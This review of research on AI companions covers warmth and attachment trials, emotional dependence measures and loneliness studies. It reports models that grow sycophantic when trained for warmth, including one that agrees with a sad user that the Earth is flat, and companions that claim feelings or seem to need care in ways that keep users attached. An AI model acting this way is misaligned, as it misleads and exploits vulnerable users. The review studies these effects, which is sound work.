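
| What participants reported | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
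| Feeling connected to and understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |
| Relying on the AI for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |

Separation distress, the researchers' term for sadness at the end of the week's conversations, rose by about two points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same month, the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. In a good human relationship, understanding deepens as the early excitement fades. In this study both declined, yet people became sadder about parting.

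The trial also measured participants' behaviour. At the end, they learned that the servers would shut down and could either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, yet 44% did so. Some of this was surely politeness, but the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. On average, the warm versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the reserved ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. The goodbyes are therefore better evidence that regular contact creates some attachment than that warmth does.

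The researchers tested whether liking and wanting diverged in individuals by estimating a trend in each for every participant. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging participants found the AI, and wanting by separation distress. Liking and wanting both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the AI more but want it less. The remaining 23.0% came to want it more but like it less, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency.

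Relationship-seeking behaviour made this pattern more common. The researchers expressed the difference as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected. The number was 23 for relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding AI, a difference in risk of about 4 percentage points, and also 23 for emotional compared with political topics. It was 11 for a relationship-seeking model discussing emotional topics, the combination closest to real companionship, compared with a relationship-avoiding model discussing politics.

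These figures are an early warning, not a count of people dependent on AI. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it groups someone whose liking for the AI fell very slightly with someone who came to find it tedious. Feeling sad when a conversation ends is also only a rough measure of wanting another one, and is far short of clinical addiction.

The month of conversations did little for people's health. Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after. Relationship-seeking behaviour made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 ± 0.05 standard deviations) or social health (0.04 ± 0.06). It slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month.

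The topic of conversation mattered more than the AI's manner. People who discussed their feelings every day ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy. A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy group improved while the emotional group did not change, so the researchers suspect a missed benefit more than a direct harm. The AI's memory had little effect on most outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed it.

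The model was small and old by current standards, and a newer one might sustain a more convincing or more useful relationship. The researchers paid members of the general public to hold short conversations on topics from a menu. Someone who talks for three hours a night to a companion of her own choosing could benefit or suffer far more. The results may also not hold in other countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) found that human-like design made people anthropomorphise a chatbot more in every country sampled, but design choices that increased trust or engagement in one country could reduce them in another.

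### What the user brings

People also differ in how human they find the same companion. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships compared with the games.

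Participants differed widely in how much of a mind they saw in Replika, such as whether they thought it could feel pain or love, make plans or be aware of itself. People who said on the first day that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to later rated the chatbot as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40). Scores on a standard loneliness scale did not predict these ratings (0.03). Someone can be lonely without wanting to talk to anyone, so screening users for loneliness alone could miss the people most likely to treat a companion as a person.

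Participants who anthropomorphised Replika more also reported larger and more positive effects on their interactions with friends and family. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as human-like, which in turn changes their other relationships. The evidence for the second step is weak, because the researchers did not vary how human-like the chatbot was and the broader measure of social health showed no such link. People who anthropomorphised the word games also reported larger effects from playing them, which suggests that some participants give higher answers to both kinds of question.

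Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept using Replika, compared with 62% of the word-game group who had kept playing. So not everyone who tries a human-like companion keeps using it. But the participants had not chosen Replika for themselves, and a daily crossword is also a strong habit, so we can learn little from this result about people who seek out a companion and keep using it.

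### Warmth and reliability

Warmth can also make a companion less accurate, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Naveed and Fain found that people gave lower ratings to an assistant that put accuracy before agreement. Giving such an assistant a kinder manner might raise its ratings, but it could also reduce its accuracy.

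Researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one more warmly while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks, and the warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises, then agrees that it is flat.

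Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' lower accuracy. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on the knowledge test, and they still refused harmful requests. Their replies were shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference. When the team trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so retraining alone was not the cause. Asking for warmth in the model's standing instructions, without retraining, also reduced accuracy, but the losses were smaller and less consistent.

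The steering vector had a similar effect. As the researchers raised the dose from −1.5 to 1.5, a wider range than they used with participants in the main trials, the model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. A companion that becomes more affectionate may therefore also become less willing to tell users they are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when users were sad, as people seeking comfort often are.

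Neither result shows that warmth must reduce honesty. Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as part of a warm style, and validation is close to agreement, so their training may have taught the models to agree as well as to be warm. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Whether either method would preserve both qualities is not yet known.

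In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each character responded to 4,950 opinions from users who wanted agreement. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest of the 13, the more agreeable characters agreed less often.

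But most of the models agreed less when playing a character than when answering as a generic assistant. On a scale where 1 means constant agreement, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 as an assistant and an average of 0.05 in character. A companion with a definite personality may therefore be better at disagreeing than one without. The test used opinions, many of which have no right answer, so it is a better measure of deference than of factual reliability.

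### Choosing how warm a companion should be

In the British trials, moderate warmth produced the strongest attachment. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a dose of about 0.5 and were lower at a dose of 1, perhaps because the model's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off. The researchers compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. A typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.3, already close to the peak. A developer who made a very warm companion moderately warm could therefore make users more attached to it.

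Reducing attachment would mean making companions less warm than a typical assistant. Users would lose little practical help, since they found the reserved versions just as helpful and grew to like them more over time. However, the companions would make a worse first impression, which is what most training and product tests measure. Collecting ratings later would reduce the pressure towards warmth but not remove it, because the warm versions were still 4 points ahead after 20 sessions. If both trends continued linearly, the reserved versions would catch up after about 12 more sessions, but the trial did not run that long.

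There is also a good case for keeping some warmth. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses. With about 400 people at each dose and roughly half of them saying goodbye, the 15.8% is only about 30 people. Still, it suggests that a cold reply to a friendly gesture can hurt. Warmth also lifted people's mood a little and made them more comfortable confiding. Someone who has told nobody about a diagnosis, for example, may mention it only to an AI that replies kindly.

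Relationship-seeking versions neither improved nor worsened people's health over the month, which also counts against treating warmth as a harm in itself. Attachment can be worth having if it comes with something the person needs, as it does with a good neighbour. The objection to the warmest companions is that the trial found more attachment without finding such a benefit. On this evidence, a slightly reserved manner, around −0.5, is a reasonable default for a general assistant because it did not leave people feeling bad, whereas the coldest version did. The trial cannot show that this manner is best for wellbeing, because manner had no measurable effect on wellbeing.

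Another option is to let users choose the personality, and some companies already offer a choice between friendly and professional ones. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) studied an assistant whose personality people could adjust. Participants mostly enjoyed its human-like qualities and often treated it like a human partner. The study warns that these qualities can also create misplaced trust, and recommends telling users explicitly that the system is a bot.

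A warmth setting respects users' preferences, but the level they like best may also be the one that makes them most attached. If the setting is only a prompt, a user can undo it by asking the companion to be more affectionate. That is fine for someone who has changed her mind, but less so for someone who chose a reserved manner earlier in the day because she knows she tends to want more affection late at night. A steering vector would be harder to override this way, and a company could also delay any increase in warmth until the next day.

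Developers who offer such a setting need to test accuracy at every level, including when users say they are sad or state a false belief. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models passed standard capability tests, so those tests would not reveal the problem.

### Whether a companion should speak of its own feelings

In the same interview, Pattie Maes, who works with Pataranutaporn at MIT, proposes a stricter rule that an AI should never refer to its own beliefs, intentions, goals or experiences. She argues that it doesn't have any, and that such talk encourages people to see it as more human and more intelligent than it is.

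The rule would still allow a good deal of warmth. Suppose a user says he has finally phoned his father after two years. The companion could not reply, "I'm so proud of you, I've been thinking about you all day", but it could say, "That can't have been easy. How did he sound?" The second reply is arguably kinder because it keeps the focus on the user. The rule would also stop a companion from saying it gets lonely when the user goes out.

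Some of the trial evidence supports Maes's concern. After a month with relationship-seeking versions, people were more inclined to believe that AI in general is conscious, but a single session did not have this effect. The AI's claims to have feelings are a plausible cause. However, the steering vector combined them with humour, self-disclosure and personal interest, so the trial cannot show which of these changed people's beliefs.

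Maes's rule might not reduce attachment much. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted human-like behaviours in conversations between GPT-4o and several kinds of simulated user. Relationship-building behaviour was more common than claims about internal states with every kind of user, and the rule would still allow much of it. If people respond to social cues automatically, a companion can also prompt a social response without claiming feelings.

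Taken literally, the rule would also forbid useful sentences such as "I think you're wrong about this", which refers to a belief and which a sycophantic companion ought to say more often. The companion could instead say that the evidence is against the user's view, but that works better for a question about vaccines than for one about whether to forgive a sister. A narrower ban on claims of emotion, bodily experience and personal need would remove most of the deception and still let the companion disagree.

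Pataranutaporn points out that people enjoy theatre, films and video games in which characters have feelings, and he thinks the danger begins when they can no longer tell fiction from reality. A role-playing app could hardly follow Maes's rule, because a character such as a detective needs beliefs and intentions. An exception for fiction would work where the story has a clear beginning and end. It would be harder to apply to a virtual girlfriend, because the whole relationship is fictional and nothing marks when the user has stepped out of it.

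There is little direct evidence on such rules. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) lists similar proposals, such as removing the word "I", stating that the system is not human, and naming who made it. It also records whether the source of each proposal measured its effects, which some sources did not. Researchers could test Maes's rule by building one steering vector for claims of feeling and another for friendly attention to the user, then comparing how attached people are after a month with each.

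## Emotional dependence and how it is measured

A man who opens his companion app every evening may simply enjoy it, may need it to calm down before bed, or may have tried and failed several times to stop. Researchers have described all three situations as attachment, dependence or addiction, often without defining the term. The difference matters to designers because someone who cannot break the habit needs help, unlike someone who simply enjoys the app.

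### Attachment, reliance, problematic use and addiction

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists the four functions of a bond in classic attachment theory. A person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it when distressed (a safe haven), draws enough security from it to explore the world (a secure base), and suffers when separated from it. A toddler at a playground shows all four when she keeps her father in sight, runs to him after a fall, goes back to the climbing frame, and cries if he leaves. In psychology, liking something or using it often is not enough to count as attachment.

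Someone who uses a chatbot for reassurance relies on it, as others rely on a sister or a long run, and this reliance is not a disorder. It becomes emotional dependence when the person is distressed without the chatbot or neglects other sources of support. Problematic use adds a loss of control, where the habit crowds out other priorities or the person continues despite conflict and harm. Behavioural addiction is the narrowest category, and researchers who want to keep it narrow argue that loose criteria would classify ordinary habits as illnesses.

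Hours of use cannot show whether someone is emotionally dependent on a chatbot. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people may talk to a chatbot equally often, one for fun and the other because it has become her main way of managing distress.

### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers therefore use questionnaires. The largest trial of ordinary ChatGPT use, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, measured four outcomes with existing scales. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) identifies these scales.

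| Outcome | Scale | What it covers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | How often someone feels left out, isolated or without company | 1–4 |
| Socialisation | LSNS-6 | How many relatives and friends someone hears from, can confide in or could call on for help | 0–5 |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9 | Needing the other party and suffering when apart | 1–5 |
| Problematic use | PCUS | Compulsive use of ChatGPT and its effects on daily life | 1–5 |

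Each score is an average over several questions, which can hide an unusual pattern. Someone who gives the highest answer to three of the nine dependence questions and the lowest to the other six scores 2.3. Someone who gives three middling answers and six slightly lower ones gets the same score, although only the first person reports anything severe.

The dependence scale also began as a measure of relationships between people, and researchers have borrowed many other scales from work on social media, smartphones and the internet. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that questions about craving and withdrawal may mix emotional with functional dependence. A programmer who panics when ChatGPT goes down an hour before a deadline could score highly without feeling any affection for it. Other scales measure only the strength of the bond and include no signs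 of dependence.

### The four-week trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave people ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the accounts for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They offered $100 for finishing, and 981 of the 2,539 people they recruited finished.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a form of chatbot and a type of conversation. The chatbot used text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant and professional one. Some participants received a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on their most treasured memory, and others received a practical one, such as how to budget. The rest could talk about anything. This gave nine combinations, with about 109 people in each.

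The March 2025 version of the paper reported that both voices were associated with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text, and that personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence. The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

The revised account is safer to rely on. The earlier comparisons adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which can undo the randomisation because participants chose how long to use it after they knew which version they had. They spent longer with the voice versions. Suppose an engaging voice keeps even contented users talking for ten minutes, while only very lonely users type for that long. Comparing ten-minute users would then make the voice appear to reduce loneliness, even if it had no effect.

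Finding no detectable effect does not rule out small ones. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of chatbot use a day, and many in the voice groups had never used voice before and could also type. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show what would have happened without one. Participants were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start, but this might have happened anyway.

Assigning a topic did affect whether participants would rather discuss personal matters with a human or an AI, which the four scales do not measure. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined this preference in the same 981 participants and found that daily conversations shifted it towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

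Two shorter experiments in the same paper suggest how this happens. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI or a person. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. People rated the AI's support as better than a person's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made them more willing to choose it next time, whatever they had wanted at first. The human listeners were strangers recruited for the study, so a close friend might have done better. A stated preference is also much weaker than dependence, though it is a plausible first step towards it.

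### Why heavier users fared worse

In the finding that drew the most attention, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The 10% of participants who used it longest became significantly more dependent, reported more problematic use and socialised less. Because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, this is a correlation. Long conversations might make people dependent, or people who were already struggling might talk for longer.

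Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, favour the second explanation. They imagine a participant, Jonny, who starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, uses the chatbot heavily and improves to 22. He is still lonelier than most people at the end, and they argue that the analysis would link his heavy use to that final score and miss his improvement. They also think a few minutes of use a day is too little to make people lonely, and that the effects are too small to matter much in practice.

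The example is weaker than their general point. The analysis took starting scores into account, so it would have predicted a high final score for Jonny. He did better than that, so his case would have counted in favour of heavy use. But the adjustment cannot account for anything the starting scores miss. A participant whose marriage broke down in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT for an hour a night, and the data would look the same as if the chatbot had harmed her. The problem is worse for dependence and problematic use, because the researchers first measured these at the end of the first week, when some people may already have formed a habit.

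Ophir and colleagues accept that none of this shows that heavy use is safe. Four weeks is a short time, and vulnerable people may respond differently from the average participant.

### What ChatGPT's own records show

Phang and colleagues looked for dependence outside the trial. They built 25 automatic classifiers, each a language model prompted with a question about a conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the assistant had used a pet name. They ran these on more than three million conversations without any person reading them. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak to ChatGPT, and compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

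Even among about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The emotional conversations came mainly from the top tenth of these users, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users' rates stayed level or fell, but a small group's rose. An average over all users would therefore hide the few people who matter most in measuring emotional dependence.

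The team also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies. Power users were slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would distress them, though only a minority of each group saw it as a friend. Among the about 400 respondents with enough English conversations to analyse, those who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more affection and sought more support in their conversations, so the classifiers seem to detect something real.

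Such records can be misleading about causes, such as whether voice makes people more emotional. On the live service, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where Fang and colleagues assigned the format at random, text conversations were more emotional and people disclosed more about themselves in them. The most likely explanation is that people who want an intimate conversation tend to choose voice.

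### A small share of a very large number

Phang and colleagues deliberately studied heavy users, so their results don't show how common dependence is. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It looked for attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is closer to emotional dependence than to fondness.

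ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users in early 2025, and 0.15% of them is about 600,000 people. By October OpenAI was reporting 800 million, which raises the figure to 1.2 million. Briefly's *The Emotional Implications of the AI Risk Report 2026* gives 490,000 and describes these people as showing increasing dependency. But 490,000 would imply only about 327 million users, and a share measured in a single week cannot show an increase. A weekly share also doesn't give a total for the year. If the same people show these signs every week, the yearly total is about 1.2 million, but if different people show them each week, it could be many times higher.

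Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose that 1,500 people in a million are dependent, and that a classifier detects 80% of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand others. It would flag 1,200 dependent people and about 1,000 others, so 45% of its flags would be wrong, and the reported share would be 0.22% instead of 0.15%. A slightly stricter or looser classifier could easily halve or double the estimate even if users hadn't changed.

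Definitions make an even larger difference. In the British trials of relationship-seeking AI, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, about 150 times OpenAI's share. The two figures are compatible because the trials counted mild divergences between wanting and liking, while OpenAI counted explicit signs of dependence in what people write. OpenAI's figure would therefore miss anyone who never mentions their dependence to ChatGPT.

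### Who is at risk

Loneliness is a poor way to identify dependent users. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed survey data from 467 adults in Britain and the United States who used AI socially, three-quarters of them mainly through general assistants. They used a statistical method to group people with similar combinations of answers and found five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it.

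The groups differed strongly in how much the AI met their need for closeness and belonging, but only weakly in how lonely they were. People in the closer groups also tended to value the AI for its usefulness, and some had deep bonds without believing that it had feelings. A company could therefore not find its most attached users by looking for people who were lonely, had no practical use for the product or thought it was conscious. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it cannot show whether the bond had reduced anyone's loneliness or whether less lonely people form such bonds anyway. An earlier typology that Sahandi and Banks cite has separate groups for "fulfilled dependent" and "lonely light" users, which also suggests that people are often dependent without being lonely, or lonely without being dependent.

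A better candidate is attachment anxiety, the tendency to worry about rejection by other people. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* reports research by Heng and Zhang in which people with more of this anxiety had more problematic use. Stronger emotional attachment to the AI accounted for part of the link, especially among people inclined to see it as human-like. Someone who worries about rejection has reason to prefer a partner who always answers. Fang and colleagues found more dependence in people who had used companion apps before the trial, and in those who trusted the chatbot or saw it as a friend. But they measured trust and friendship only at the end, so these may be results of dependence as much as causes.

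*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language community who were in romantic relationships with AI. It concludes that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it. If so, the same companion could help one woman regain her confidence after a divorce and lead another to withdraw further from her friends, which would explain why studies of companions reach such different conclusions.

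If companions amplify differences between people, someone who starts one point lonelier than another person should finish more than one point lonelier. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the differences narrowed. Each extra point of loneliness at the start was associated with about 0.88 extra points at the end, and for problematic use the figure was 0.72. Some narrowing is expected, because extreme scores are partly due to chance and tend to be less extreme when measured again. The trial also involved ordinary users and short conversations, while Pang and colleagues studied people in love. Even so, the amplifier effect describes well what those 30 people said, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for users in general.

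In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) puts more weight on the product. A companion seems to offer empathy, conversation, availability and freedom from judgement together, whereas a friend is sometimes busy and a dog cannot discuss a bad day. De Freitas argues that this combination makes it a "hyper attachment" object, one that draws unusually strong attachment behaviour. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship in closeness. The difference may come from the products or from who chooses them.

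De Freitas adds that companions can appear to need care. A user who feels responsible for a companion that seems sad has a reason to stay even when he doesn't want comfort. Older people who have lost a spouse or a pet may be especially susceptible because they have fewer others to look after. Adolescents may be too, since their sensitivity to social cues develops before their impulse control. Neither prediction has much direct evidence yet.

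### Attachment, addiction or neither

De Freitas claims that companion users show all four marks of attachment. A team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo disagreed in a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which Dolan describes. They examined what 12 original studies of robots and chatbots had measured, and found that people form meaningful bonds with these systems but that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They think that involvement varies widely and that no single path leads from warm feelings to a clinical disorder.

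One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika, and 90% reported moderate to high social support from it. That is evidence of companionship, but not of everything the label implies. Feeling supported is only part of having a safe haven, and the survey result isn't evidence about separation or a secure base.

De Freitas's own evidence has a similar gap. In attachment theory, one figure serves all four functions for the same person, and his evidence cannot establish that because it comes from different people using different products. The evidence for closeness comes partly from interviews with 14 Replika users, for separation distress from Reddit posts after an update, and for a safe haven from experiments that measured loneliness. For a secure base, which he calls the most tentative part, he relies mainly on a six-week study of college students and a survey of teenagers.

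The review was not meant to be exhaustive, the records of its original search no longer exist, and it covers work only up to 2025. Some of that work concerned robots and scripted chatbots, which are poor guides to a companion built on a current language model. The review concludes only that attachment has not been proven, so better studies could still find it. On the evidence so far, though, Impram and Szabo have the stronger case, because some users plainly show some of the four functions but nobody has demonstrated all four.

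The case for calling emotional dependence on chatbots an addiction starts with users' own accounts. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes people who could think of little besides the chatbot, failed to quit and became distressed without access. The most common type was escapist role play, in which users became absorbed in a fictional world and sometimes preferred it to their own lives. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had had AI partners, and participants compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating such use as a behavioural addiction that may also make psychosis more likely in vulnerable people.

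These accounts show that some people lose control of their use, which is serious whatever it is called, but they do not establish a new disorder. Chen and Hiniker's participants also reported better wellbeing and fewer symptoms of mental illness, which is unusual for an addiction. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens users' grief after Replika removed its erotic features to withdrawal, but attachment explains that grief at least as well, since people also grieve when a spouse dies. Exposure alone does not make most people dependent either, since few participants in Guingrich and Graziano's trial kept using Replika. That does not rule out addiction in some users, because most people who try gambling do not become addicted, but some do.

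### What would settle it

A trial like the one by Fang and colleagues could hardly have detected severe dependence. If 0.15% of users have it, a sample of 981 people would include one or two who do. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.15% to 0.3%, researchers would need about 16,000 people in each group. Recruiting people who already use companions heavily would be far more practical. If 10% of them met a strict definition of problematic use, about 700 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference between 10% and 15%.

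Ophir and colleagues want future trials to randomly assign how much people use a companion. Pushing vulnerable people to use one more would be unethical, but researchers could offer a random half of heavy users help in cutting down, then compare the two halves, including people who declined the help. If heavy use causes dependence, the group offered help should improve. If distress causes heavy use, cutting down should change little or might leave people worse off. Researchers would have to measure participants before offering help, follow them for many months, and keep tracking those who drop out.

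To settle the dispute over attachment, one study would have to test all four functions in the same people. Researchers could record whom participants contact after a bad day, and whether they take on more in their lives when the companion is available. A planned week without it, at a randomly chosen time, would show whether they miss it as they would a friend or struggle to function. As De Freitas suggests, the questions should separate wanting comfort from feeling responsible for the AI. To test for addiction, clinicians who do not know which group each participant is in would need to ask about failed attempts to stop and harm to work, sleep or relationships. They would also need to check whether depression or another existing condition explains the pattern better.

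## Effects on loneliness and on time with other people

Someone can depend on an AI companion and still feel less lonely because of it. Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less social connection than one wants, which is different from being alone. A widower who sees his daughter once a month, for example, may not feel lonely. A companion could therefore make a person feel less lonely while also taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. Researchers call this loss of time with other people social displacement.

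AI companions relieve loneliness within a single conversation, but most trials lasting several weeks have found little or no lasting reduction. Over a year, people who use companions more tend to fare slightly worse, though it is unclear whether the companions are the cause.

### One conversation and one week

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to one of five 15-minute activities. Some talked to a friendly chatbot, and others talked to the same chatbot but believed it was a person. The rest talked to another participant, watched YouTube or sat alone with their thoughts. Before and after the activity, everyone answered three questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about feelings such as being left out. The table gives average scores out of 100.

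| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot that people believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a stranger did. It also appears to have relieved it more than YouTube did, but with only 37 people in the YouTube group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of a few points from YouTube. The groups were small because the researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question. The results held when the researchers included them. The second row is the least reliable, because only 37% of the people in that group believed the deception and the researchers analysed only those who did.

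In an older experiment, described in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, everyone talked to a human, but researchers told some participants it was a chatbot. People who talked about their feelings felt better and more understood than people who talked about their schedule, and the benefit was the same whether they thought they were talking to a human or a chatbot. In a single conversation, the replies seem to matter more than who the user believes wrote them.

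De Freitas and colleagues tested which replies help with loneliness by giving GPT-4 three different sets of instructions and having 1,381 people talk to one version each. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses. It did not change with a chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People also felt more heard by the companion, meaning that they felt it had understood them and paid attention. They rated it 71 out of 100 on this measure, compared with 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot.

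Feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage than its conversational skill did. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between the chatbots, because people rated both qualities and their loneliness in the same sitting, and someone who enjoyed the chat may have answered all the questions favourably. The formal assistant was also colder than most general assistants, so the companion's advantage doesn't show that lonely people need a specialised companion app.

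The researchers also ran a week-long study. They asked one group to talk to the companion for 15 minutes a day and another only to report how lonely they felt, and 314 and 362 people respectively completed all seven days. Chatbot users' average loneliness score was 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. If the relief had lasted, seven such falls would have totalled 41 points, more than the average score before a session, so most of it must have worn off by the next session. Loneliness fell gradually over the week, but at a similar rate in the group without the chatbot. In his later review, De Freitas describes the relief as "acute rather than durable".

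Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the published research, also reports that the loneliest people benefited most. That is encouraging, but lonelier people have more room to improve, and unusually high loneliness scores tend to fall on a second measurement even without an AI companion.

### Two to six weeks

Even if the relief fades overnight, daily conversations might gradually make someone less lonely, for example by making them more confident with people. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial there that tested for a lasting effect. The psychologists Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or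 writing one sentence in a journal.

Only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam's users ended up no less lonely than the journal writers, although they reported a less negative mood just after chatting than the journal writers did after writing. This fits with the published version of De Freitas and colleagues' research, in which a chatbot relieved loneliness more than journaling did, since they measured loneliness straight after the activity and the Canadian team measured it after two weeks.

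Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that Sam failed even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and that students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, because giving it makes them feel that they matter. A more practical explanation is that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group. A third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end.

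The trial does not distinguish between these explanations. The human pairs also had an advantage, because they had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, and they lived among hundreds of potential friends. A housebound person may have nobody else to talk to, and Dunn thinks companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults.

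De Freitas's account of caregiving suggests that designing a companion to need looking after would backfire, even if giving care is what users miss, because they may give it care that they would otherwise give to other people. He predicts that feeling responsible for the AI will help to explain why some users see less of other people, even after researchers account for the comfort those users get from it. Nobody has yet tested this prediction.

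A six-week trial of a wellness app had a more favourable result. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use an app called Flourish or join a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks about the user's mood, talks it over briefly and suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment or going for a walk. Loneliness fell in both groups during the term, as students settled in, but it fell slightly faster among those with the app. App users also felt they belonged more at their college.

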